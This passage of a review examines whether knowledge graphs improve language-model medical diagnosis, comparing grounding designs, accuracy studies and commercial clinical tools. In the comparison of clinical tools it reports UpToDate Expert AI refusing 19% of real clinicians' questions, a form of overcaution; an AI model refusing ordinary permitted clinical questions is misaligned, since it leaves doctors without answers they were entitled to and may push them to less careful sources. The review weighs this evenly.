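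Some of the paths were useless. One led from "consulting with" to "consultation-action", and others returned findings already in the note, such as a raised white cell count. A current model might ignore more of the bad paths than GPT-3.5 did, but it would also gain less from the good ones.

### Letting the model guide the search

DR.KNOWS chooses its paths before the language model reads the note. In other designs, the language model guides the search.

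*Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests questions to ask a patient rather than diagnoses, but its search method would work for either. The system expands outward from each of the patient's findings and keeps the concepts that several expansions reach. In the worked example, expanding from all four findings would reach Addison disease every time. The system also works in the other direction, with the model first proposing possible diagnoses. Software then finds the shortest paths from the patient's findings to each diagnosis, and the model picks the most relevant path.

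The second method can only support diagnoses the model has already proposed. If the model doesn't propose Addison disease, the software never looks for a path to it. A path between two concepts also nearly always exists if it is allowed to be long enough. For a 35-year-old man with sharp stomach pains and gas, one path ran from flatulence to abdominal symptom, diarrhoeal disease, digestive system disease and hepatobiliary disease (disease of the liver or bile ducts). Each step may be a valid relation, but the path mostly moves through broad categories and gives no reason to think this man has liver disease.

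A model can also write database queries, for example in Cypher, a language many graph databases use. A Cypher query can retrieve every disease that has both hyperpigmentation and high potassium as findings. The database runs the query and the model reads the result. The database applies the conditions exactly, so if the graph labels the finding "hyperpigmentation", a query for "tanned skin" returns nothing.

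Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that when GPT-4.1 made up the names of concepts, none of its queries returned anything. They then had software look up the real names first and gave the model examples showing which way the relations run. With these changes, and up to two attempts to correct a query that failed or came back empty, 82% of queries returned a result, though a query that returns a result can still be the wrong one.

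An empty result is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that it may be the correct answer, the query may misrepresent the question, or the graph may lack the fact. A model that keeps loosening the query until it returns a result might find a disease that fits only because the query no longer includes the most informative finding.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) limits the model more tightly. An intermediate program can read, but not change, a graph of diseases and symptoms built from UMLS. It can consider only diseases that the graph supports and ask the patient only about things the graph defines. It then passes the evidence to an ordinary language model, which writes the answer without those limits.

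Models can also do this kind of search without a graph. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to search and what to search for, rewarding it for useful searches as well as correct diagnoses. The model searches more than 16,000 disease profiles, over 150,000 patient records and 27 million items of biomedical literature. These sources cover far more than any curated graph, but a similar patient's record is weaker evidence than a fact that experts have checked.

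### Restricting the model to paths in the graph

All the designs so far let the model write things that the graph doesn't contain. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents this while the model is writing its reasoning path. Before the model starts, software collects all the paths within two hops of the concepts in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, an index of every permitted beginning. Each time the model chooses a word or piece of a word, the software blocks any choice that wouldn't lead to a stored path. In the worked example, after "high potassium → found in →" the model could choose only from the 25 diseases with that link.

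This guarantees that every path is in the graph. The researchers compared the method with and without the restriction on a set of general-knowledge questions. Without it, the model answered about as many questions correctly, but only 48.1% of the paths it wrote for those questions were in the graph. For example, when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell came from, the unrestricted model wrote a path saying that he was born in Tampa and then gave the correct answer, Mobile, Alabama.

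The restriction applies only to the path. A path can be in the graph and still be irrelevant to the question, and once the path is complete, the model writes its proposed answer freely. The system produces ten paths and proposed answers and passes them to a second, general-purpose model, which writes the final answer without any restriction. Without the second model, the share of the system's answers that were correct on these questions fell from 61% to 33%. A doctor using such a system for diagnosis could trust that every step of the path is in the graph but would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows.

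Some papers use "constrain" for something much weaker than software that prevents the model from choosing certain words. *GraphDx* (2026) describes a program that tracks a patient's findings, scores possible diseases, and puts a summary of the results into the prompt of the language model that talks to the patient. The paper says this constrains the model to medically valid paths, but the model can disregard the prompt.

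### Looking up the diagnosis without a model

The scoring in the worked example doesn't need a language model. Geneticists have used similar programs for years, and *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* reviews several. Phenomizer compares the patient's coded findings with those of each disease in HPO. If two findings differ, it looks for the most specific category they share, so a near match still adds to the disease's score. BOQA also uses the frequency of each finding and allows for errors in the patient's list. PhenoTips can consider findings the patient doesn't have and how common each disease is.

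*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared one such program, Exomiser, with seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Exomiser ranked the right diagnosis first more often than any of them, though the newest models tested are now well out of date. Several of the researchers belong to the group that developed Exomiser. The program also started from findings already coded in HPO, 16 per case on average, so it did not have to translate words like "tanned" into medical terms like "hyperpigmentation".

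A graph lookup gives the same answer every time for the same findings, and a doctor can follow the arithmetic, but it cannot recover if a finding is missing or the graph has a gap. A language model is much better at reading a note, so an obvious approach is for the model to propose the findings, the doctor to confirm them and the lookup to rank the diseases. The model would then use its parametric knowledge to interpret the note, but not to choose the diagnosis.

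### How much still comes from the model

The designs differ most in which decisions they leave to parametric knowledge:

| Design | What the graph supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Paths in the prompt, as in DR.KNOWS | Facts and candidate diagnoses | The final diagnosis and the reasoning |
| Paths to diagnoses that the model proposes | Links between findings and diagnoses | The candidates and the choice of path |
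| Query writing | The results of each query | The query, its interpretation and the answer |
| Decoding restricted to graph paths | Every step of the path | The choice of path and the answer |
| Lookup without a model | The ranking and the reasons for it | Nothing, unless a model reads the note |

In *ReGraM* (2026), this division depends on how much the search finds. If the search returns at least ten facts, the prompt tells the model to answer only from them, although nothing enforces that instruction. If it returns fewer, the model writes the missing triples itself, using permitted concepts and relations, and a reviewing step checks them. These triples look like facts from the graph, but they come from the model's weights. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping such sources distinguishable when systems store or act on conclusions. Doctors reading the evidence also need to know which source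 each fact came from, as they do when a curated graph contains model-written entries.

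## Does graph grounding make diagnoses more accurate?

Graph grounding can make diagnoses more accurate, but it usually adds little when the model is already strong and the graph holds published medical facts. When researchers ran the same model with and without a graph, accuracy often changed by only a point or two. The large gains come mostly from older or smaller models, from systems that also search patient records or textbooks, and from tests that resemble the material the system searches. Graphs seem most likely to help with rare diseases, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

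### The favourable results

To measure what a graph adds, researchers have to run the same model on the same cases with and without the graph. Ideally, they also test the model with the graph's information written as ordinary text, because a gain might come from the extra information rather than the graph structure.

*MedRAG* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gains. An older toolkit for medical retrieval has the same name. The study used the records of 551 patients with chronic pain at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, covering 33 different diagnoses. The system finds records of similar patients and adds facts from a graph about how similar diseases differ. For example, sitting usually eases the pain of lumbar canal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, but makes sciatica worse. GPT-4o named the right diagnosis for 60% of the test patients without the graph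 and 73% with it. GPT-4o seems to have had the similar patients' records both times, so the difference should come from the graph. All seven models improved, by amounts ranging from 4 points for GPT-4o mini to 41 points for Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker model.

The test set included only about a tenth of the patients, so GPT-4o's 13 points amount to about seven people. The graph is also unusual, because the researchers extracted it from the hospital's own records and then had a language model add features of each disease. When they removed the added features, the system's accuracy fell from 68% to 49%. The small Llama model it ran on had scored 43% with no graph. Most of the benefit therefore came from facts that a language model could already state.

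They also tested the system on 1,470 computer-generated patients from a public dataset, DDXPlus. The graph system got 68% right and ordinary retrieval got 57%. But a method without a graph, which searched the records repeatedly while writing its answer, got 67%.

*Medical Graph RAG* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on sets of medical questions, including MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its graph links concepts in patient records to 4.8 million papers, 30,000 textbooks and the definitions in UMLS. GPT-4 answered 78% of the MedQA questions correctly on its own, 88% with ordinary text retrieval and 91% with the graph, so text retrieval accounts for ten of the 13 points gained. The graph helped a much weaker model more. Llama 2 13B answered 43% correctly on its own, 48% with text retrieval and 66% with the graph.

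Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *medIKAL*, tested something closer to a doctor's task. They collected 10,450 Chinese medical records and asked three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model, for the diagnoses. Their system raised the F-score by 1.1 to 1.5 points out of 100. Some of that gain probably came from summarising each record first, which doesn't need a graph.

*TRACE* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the cleanest comparisons. It tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on ten cancer tasks and drew all the retrieved material from the same collection of textbooks, guidelines and papers. The model averaged 72.8% on its own, 73.3% with text retrieval, 73.6% with a standard graph method and 74.8% with the researchers' own graph. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the three tasks made up of exam questions. On the two tasks that used hospital records, the model scored 62.2% with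 the researchers' graph and 62.3% with text retrieval.

Zheng and colleagues trained a diagnostic system to search disease profiles, patient records and medical literature. It only partly counts as graph grounding, because the disease profiles contain more than 250,000 pairs of a disease and a finding, which are much like the triples in a knowledge graph, but the rest is records and text. They compared the same models alone, with retrieval and after training. One set of test cases came from patients with rare diseases at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai.

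| Study | Model | Test | No added material | Text or records | Graph or trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Chronic pain patients | not tested | 60% | 73% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | MedQA exam | 78% | 88% | 91% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen 72B | Chinese medical records | 39.1 (F-score) | not tested | 40.4 (F-score) |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | Ten cancer tasks | 72.8% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
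| Zheng and colleagues | Baichuan-M2 | Rare diseases, Xinhua | 28% | 36% | 39% |

Two other studies report gains that are hard to attribute to a graph. *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) turned cancer patients' long records into graphs of dated events, matched these to a graph of treatment guidelines, and asked models for a summary and a recommendation. Three language models scored the results from 1 to 5, but the study did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The models' scores correlated fairly well with those of three oncologists (about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

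With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the three judges, the summaries of Chinese hospital records scored 2.7 with standard text retrieval and 5.0 with the full system. When the researchers removed two of the steps that match a patient to the guidelines, the score fell by only 0.4. When they also removed the step that condenses the record, it fell by another 1.8, to about the same as standard text retrieval. Another method, which condenses long material without a graph, scored 4.5. The gain seems to come mainly from condensing years of notes into a form the model can use.

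The system that He and colleagues built for polycystic ovary syndrome was 6.55% more accurate than single language models on a clinical dataset. But it combines a graph with several cooperating models and the guideline's "two of three" rule, so the gain may come from the rule, which a doctor could apply without a graph.

### What the model already knows

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru attribute the small gains to models having already learned most of what public graphs contain. They argue that a graph raises accuracy only if it supplies facts the model lacks. They tested this with four OpenAI models, from the weak GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2.

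First they gave the models 150 MedQA questions, with PrimeKG as the graph. Each model answered in three ways:

1. It answered from parametric knowledge alone.
2. Software found concepts in the graph that resembled the question and gave the model the facts one hop away from them.
3. GPT-4.1 queried the graph in the way described earlier and passed on the results. It did this for all four models, so a weak model did not suffer from writing bad queries.

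They then repeated the experiment with a made-up graph of diseases, drugs and symptoms, so no model could have learned its facts in training. The questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | MedQA, alone | MedQA, nearby facts | MedQA, queries | Invented facts, alone | Invented facts, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
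| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On MedQA, adding the graph changed no score by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The queries found relevant facts, such as the standard antibiotics for a case of diphtheria, but the models seem to have known them already. In an early trial with eight questions, the graph helped the weakest model by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5. That pattern disappeared with 200 questions. This is a reason to be careful with small studies like the one on chronic pain, which tested only about 55 patients.

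To check that the difference between the two experiments came from what the models knew, the researchers put 24 textbook facts about treatments and 80 invented ones into one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph. On questions about the invented facts, the graph raised their accuracy from 22–33% to 100%.

In a further test, the researchers wrote 40 invented facts into ordinary prose and asked the model 80 questions about them. The model scored 100% both with the prose in its prompt and with software that first extracted the facts into a graph. The graph was cheaper because it could answer repeat questions without calling the model, but it was no more accurate.

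They also tested real facts that were too recent for most of the models, by asking which drug treats a given condition for 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026. The models should have been guessing, but they got about 84% right without the graph, because a drug's name often indicates its use. Names ending in "-penem" belong to antibiotics, and names ending in "-trelvir" to antivirals for COVID. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right only once in 12 attempts without the graph but got right with it. The models could also have learned some of the answers from drug trials, which researchers publish for years before a drug is approved.

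Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for Samyama, which makes the graph database they used. The MedQA result goes against the company's interest, which makes it more believable. The result on invented facts suits the company better, because it supports selling graph software to hospitals with private data. The near-perfect scores on that test were also almost guaranteed, because the graph contained the answer to every question as a single fact. A simple lookup program with no language model scored 100%. A diagnosis is rarely stored as a single fact, because someone has to weigh several findings against several diseases.

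MedQA is a weak test of diagnosis. It is multiple choice, many of its questions are about treatment or mechanisms, and the two strongest models already scored about 90%, so the graph had little room to improve their scores. But that doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 nano, which got 29% of the questions wrong, gained only 1.4 points.

PrimeKG may be the wrong graph for diagnosis, since fewer than one in twenty of its edges link a disease to a finding. GPT-4 gained ten points on the same exam when Wu and colleagues gave it text from papers and textbooks. Textbooks are at least as likely as PrimeKG to be in a model's training data, so the presence of PrimeKG in that data cannot be the whole explanation. A model can still fail to recall material from its training data when answering a question.

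The experiment also had only 150 questions, too few to detect a gain as small as the one or two points that Jia and colleagues and Lai and colleagues found. Together, the three studies suggest that a public graph raises a capable model's score on common medical questions by about zero to two points.

### Rare diseases

If a graph helps with facts a model cannot recall, it should help most with rare diseases. Facts about hydrolethalus syndrome are probably in every large model's training data, but a model trained on only a few mentions of them may recall little. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested facts that models had learned well and facts that they could not have learned, but acknowledge that they did not test the facts in between, which include those about rare diseases.

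The largest comparison here is still the one by Reese and colleagues, who tested the lookup program Exomiser against seven language models. The best of the language models was o1-preview.

| Position of the correct diagnosis | Exomiser | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the first three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Exomiser's lead grows from 12 points to 22 as the list gets longer, which makes sense if the model's main problem is failing to name the disease at all. A lookup program scores every disease in its data, so even little-known diseases get a place in the ranking. A language model has to generate the name itself, and if it doesn't, asking for ten suggestions instead of one won't help much.

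This supports the idea that curated data contains something models lack, but it doesn't test graph grounding, because nobody gave o1-preview the graph's facts to see whether it would catch up. Exomiser also started from coded findings, and o1-preview dates from 2024. In the orthopaedic study described earlier, three 2025 models each named 90% of 40 rare diseases. The scores aren't directly comparable because the cases were different, but the gap is probably smaller now.

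DeepRare, which appeared in Nature in 2026, is a newer system for the same problem. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it accepts a written description, coded findings or genetic data, and ranks the most likely of 3,134 diseases. Ten specialists in rare diseases checked its references in 180 cases and scored them 95.4% accurate on average. This score doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy, since a system can cite sound papers and still rank the wrong disease first. Ahmed and colleagues also warn against putting DeepRare and their own system in one accuracy table, because DeepRare has to find one disease among thousands, while theirs compares two it is given.

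Zheng and colleagues tested most directly whether giving a language model rare-disease material improves its diagnoses. Retrieval alone raised Baichuan-M2's accuracy on the Xinhua patients by 8 points, to 36%, and training the model to search added another 3 or 4 points.

They also removed parts of the search material one after another from their finished system, to see how much each was worth:

| Removed material | Loss on rare diseases | Loss on common diseases |
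|---|---|---|
| Medical literature | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Disease profiles | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Patient records | 4.1 points | 5.5 points |

The disease profiles, which most resemble a curated graph, contributed about twice as much for rare diseases as for common ones, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru would expect. But the search material as a whole contributed about 8 points on rare diseases and 10 on common ones, and records of similar patients contributed the most for both. The order in which sources were removed may also have affected the figures, since one source can partly make up for the loss of another. So a graph of findings seems to help more with rare diseases, but only by a few points, and examples of real patients help more than the graph does.

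### When retrieval makes the answer worse

Retrieved facts can correct a model's wrong answers, but they can also lead it to abandon right ones, and a stronger model has more right answers to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a graph leads a model to correct one in three of its wrong answers and abandon one in thirty of its right ones. Out of 100 cases, a model that starts with 60 right gains about 13 and loses 2, ending with about 71. A model that starts with 90 right gains about 3 and loses 3, so it still has about 90. A graph that greatly improves accuracy in a study of GPT-3.5 could therefore make no difference in a study of GPT-5.2.

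*Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sometimes left out correct diagnoses it had been given. A classifier (a program trained to pick a diagnosis) makes a prediction, and the language model then writes a differential diagnosis using that prediction and retrieved text. Among 96 usable outputs, the classifier was right in 88, but the language model's text mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69. Most often, the language model followed retrieved passages that supported another disease and ranked that disease above the classifier's correct answer. In one such case, the patient had polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that makes the shoulders and hips stiff. The model cited retrieved material in 94 of the 96 outputs, so nearly all the answers that left out the true diagnosis included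 a citation.

Jia and colleagues found the same problem with graphs. They ran six other published graph methods on their Chinese records, and four scored lower than Qwen alone at all three model sizes. With the largest model, the worst method scored 32.5, compared with 39.1 for Qwen alone. Some of these methods were designed for short questions and struggled with long records.

But the researchers also blame a general tendency of models to rely too heavily on the prompt and neglect what they learned in training. Their own system, medIKAL, therefore has the model produce diagnoses before it receives anything from the graph, then adds them to the graph's candidates. Without that step, the smallest Qwen scored 34.6, below the 35.5 it scored with no graph, so the graph helped that model only when its own diagnoses were among the candidates.

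The mistake can start before the model reads the retrieved facts, for example when software misses "tanned" and "K 6.1" in the note about the woman with Addison disease. A model that has to answer from those facts might then miss a diagnosis it would have made from the note alone.

medIKAL reports errors of this kind. The software could match "EF 27%", a measurement of how well the heart pumps, to a raised, reduced or normal value. A graph can also favour vague diagnoses. The findings of iron-deficiency anaemia often link to "anaemia" as well, so the general term can rank above the specific one a doctor needs.

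Extra detail can also confuse weaker models. In the pain study, the graph helped GPT-3.5 name the exact disease slightly more often, but the model's accuracy in identifying the broad type of problem fell from 83% to 71%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it could not handle the small differences between similar diseases. GPT-4o did not have this problem.

A larger graph can make a model's answers less accurate. *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (2026) describes tests of seven models with graphs extracted from PubMed papers about type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, or both. Accuracy improved most consistently when the graph's scope matched the question. Merging the graphs often lowered accuracy because the search returned more distracting facts. On one of the two sets of questions, the larger models often did as well or better with no graph.

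*Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) similarly suggests that an ordinary chatbot performed comparably to graph systems because retrieval can limit a model to an incomplete database when its training covered more. The study compared the quality of answers to research questions, so it is weaker evidence about diagnosis.

It therefore seems safer for a hospital to let the model answer first and then show it facts about the candidate diagnoses than to connect it to the largest graph available and tell it to answer only from the results. However, the graph is then less able to bring up a disease the model missed, which is where it could help most with rare diseases. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by combining both lists, but they gained only about a point.

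### When the test resembles the searched material

Accuracy also rises for a less useful reason when the test cases overlap with the material the system can search. Medical Graph RAG's tests include FakeHealth and PubHealth, two sets of health claims that the model has to label as true or false. Wu and colleagues put all the evidence papers from both sets into the material their system searches. GPT-4's accuracy then rose from 71% to 87% on FakeHealth and from 71% to 83% on PubHealth. The system could look up the papers that settle the claims, which a doctor with a new patient can't do. This overlap doesn't directly affect the MedQA scores.

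A subtler problem is that the graph can shorten the list of possible answers. The pain graph contains only diseases that occur in the hospital's records of chronic pain. A model given part of it chooses from a few dozen diagnoses, while a GP whose patient has back pain also has to consider a kidney infection or a cancer that has spread to the spine. Giving the model similar patients' records makes the test even easier, because they contain the hospital's usual names for each disease, and copying those names makes the model more likely to match the recorded answer.

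Training on the test's own dataset has the largest effect. *C-MIG* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated patients from DDXPlus to train small models to search medical text, without a graph. Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact recorded diagnosis for 3% of that dataset's test patients before training and 61% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 did so for 20%. On three other sets of questions, the trained model scored between 8% and 11%, about the same as GPT-5.2. It had learned one dataset's diseases and how the dataset names them, and the scoring gave no credit for the right disease under another name, so its result on DDXPlus does not mean it had become three times better than GPT-5.2 at diagnosis.

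The gains reported by Zheng and colleagues shrink in the same way on new data. Their trained system beat standard retrieval by 29.7 points on datasets it had trained on and by 9.7 points on two new ones. One of those two may not be entirely new, because it comes from Xinhua Hospital, which the researchers also list as a source of the records they used for training and search. A gain of 9.7 points would still matter to patients, but it is about a third of the gain on the familiar datasets.

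Curated graphs can also contain information from the test cases. Exomiser relies on HPO annotations, which cite thousands of published papers, and the cases used to compare it with language models were also published. If HPO's curators took some annotations from the same reports, Exomiser was matching a few of those patients against their own descriptions. The language models may also have been trained on these reports, so it is hard to know which method benefited more from the overlap.

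For a hospital that wants to use such a system, some overlap is legitimate, because its future patients will resemble its past ones and its doctors will keep using the same names for diseases. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru recommend grounding models in this kind of private data because public models haven't been trained on it. But a similar patient's record is only as reliable as its diagnosis. If the hospital's doctors have often mistaken Addison disease for depression, a system that searches their records will find many tired patients diagnosed with depression, and a test that uses the same records as its answer key will mark the mistake as correct.

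## Do the source-citing tools that doctors already use beat general-purpose models?

The graph systems in the last two sections are mostly research prototypes, but doctors already use commercial tools that answer medical questions with references. Two of the best known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In June 2026, one study found that general-purpose models did better than both tools on real questions doctors had asked general-purpose models, and another found that OpenEvidence did better than general-purpose models on questions taken from a source-citing tool.

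Both companies say their tools retrieve text, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge graphs. The general-purpose models in both studies could also search the web, so neither study compared sourced answers with unsourced ones.

### What the tools do

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that answers in prose and cites the papers it draws on. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues write in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* that it was trained on peer-reviewed content from partners such as the New England Journal of Medicine and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. It is free for verified US clinicians and funded by advertising.

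Wolters Kluwer launched UpToDate Expert AI in autumn 2025. It adds a language model to the company's reference work UpToDate and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI*, draws only on that work. Each answer also includes its assumptions. For example, an answer will specify that a recommendation is for an adult who is not in hospital, since a child would probably need a smaller dose (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2025).

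UpToDate is closer to a curated graph than OpenEvidence is, because experts write the text that its model answers from. Journals review the papers in OpenEvidence's library, but two sound papers can reach different conclusions, and the software then has to choose between them.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the companies behind these tools have not published their architectures, base models or training methods, so an outsider can't tell whether a poor answer came from the search or the language model. In Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, warned that selling advertising to drug companies could bias a tool. His company competes with OpenEvidence, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out such bias.

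The usage figures come from the companies themselves. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in a medical journal. Wolters Kluwer (2025) reports 3 million users, probably for UpToDate as a whole, because Expert AI was new at the time. Neither figure measures how many doctors use the tools for diagnosis.

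### The study that put general-purpose models ahead

In December 2025, researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*). For the final article, which Nature Medicine published on 12 June 2026, they switched to newer models and added a test on real questions.

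The article reports three tests. The first used 500 MedQA exam questions. The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which language models grade each answer against criteria from physicians. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's private version of GPT, and it also included the AI summary that appears above Google's search results. Twelve clinicians rated the answers in this test without knowing which system wrote them, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

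The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget, and the ratings from the researchers' replies to reviewers in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (of 100) | Real questions (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
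| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

On the 500-question exam, Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference that could easily be chance, while Gemini answered 39 more. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's results on the same exam partly agree, since their knowledge graph hardly changed any model's score.

The real questions are the strongest part of the study because no model could have seen them in training. All 12 clinicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with an agreement score of 0.10 to 0.20 out of 1, although most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

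The clinical tools lost, but the rates of harmful content and hallucination did not differ significantly between the systems. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. The researchers sorted the optional notes that raters left on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence had four notes about factual errors, against three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. It had 13 about disorganised answers and 12 about missing safety information, while no general-purpose model had more than four of either.

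UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, while the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. If UpToDate's average score includes refusals and raters gave each one the lowest score, its other answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's overall score. If raters gave each refusal a 2, the other answers averaged about 3.4. So refusals might explain much of UpToDate's lower score.

Whether a refusal is a failure depends on what the doctor does next. A GP who gets no answer about a tired patient with dark skin can look elsewhere, but might have stopped looking after a confident wrong answer. If a tool refuses one question in five, though, doctors may take those questions to a chatbot that answers everything.

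### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

One of the journal's two reviewers thought the first version had fundamental flaws. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model came first. The researchers responded by using a panel of judges from three companies: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. The reviewer called this an improvement but wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

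The reviewers also worried that models may have seen public test questions during training (contamination), so the researchers added the private questions from NYU Langone.

A third objection was that the researchers sent questions to the general-purpose models through an API, a connection for software, but typed them into the clinical tools' websites by hand. A website can shorten or format answers in ways that researchers don't control. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They also declined to match the length and format of the answers, because doctors see these as part of the tool. That is reasonable for helping a hospital decide which product to buy, but it makes it harder to tell whether the content differs.

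The researchers did not compare the quality of the citations, a limitation they acknowledge, so the study does not measure the feature that most distinguishes the clinical tools.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology in a letter to the journal's editors. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes the company's campaign on social media. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts that the company's first argument was contamination. The Medical Republic's *Ouch* adds that the company accused HealthBench of rewarding style over clinical substance. These are fair criticisms of the first two tests, but contamination can't explain the result on private questions.

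OpenEvidence has also used MedQA in its own favour. In September 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company's Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA. If contamination makes a high score from Gemini hard to interpret, Darwin's score is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer said the study "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers" and that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer. The company also said that the sample was small, others could not reproduce the study, and it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that general-purpose models benefit from being more fluent and conversational,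 but she still found the real questions the most compelling part of the study.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for an API to power their own competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, answered that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution and the journal required. He declined to comment further.

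That answer leaves open whether the request was made. The researchers recommend that hospitals develop their own language models, so they may have an interest in the result, though OpenEvidence has a much larger financial interest. The 12 clinicians didn't know which system they were rating, so neither interest could easily have influenced their ratings. But the blinding couldn't protect the choice of questions and tests, which came earlier.

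### The study that put OpenEvidence ahead

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 first lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details. The study did not include UpToDate.

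Each of 149 US physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers, shown side by side, to questions from their own specialty. They chose the better answer or called it a tie on five criteria, making 1,156 comparisons in all. The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the rest also saw the citations. The table gives the win differences in points.

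| Criterion and display | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, text only | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Accuracy, with citations | +35.7 | −9.3 | −11.2 | −15.3 |
| Source quality, text only | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Source quality, with citations | +59.3 | −7.8 | −30.1 | −21.4 |
| Ease of checking, text only | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
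| Ease of checking, with citations | +59.7 | −20.0 | −34.0 | −5.7 |

OpenEvidence won on all five criteria, including clinical usefulness and completeness, but many of the wins were narrow. When the researchers counted only answers that a physician called "much better", its accuracy lead fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45% of direct comparisons and lost in 15%, and physicians saw no difference in the other 40%.

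The ratings of source quality are hard to interpret because most raters had to judge which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing any citations. They had only clues in the text, such as the name of a guideline. Agreement on how easy an answer was to check was close to chance (a score of 9%). The ratings made with citations visible are more meaningful, but the researchers treated them as secondary because the style of the references may have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence.

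Half the raters spent about two minutes or less per comparison, which is long enough to read two answers and form an opinion but not to look up many references.

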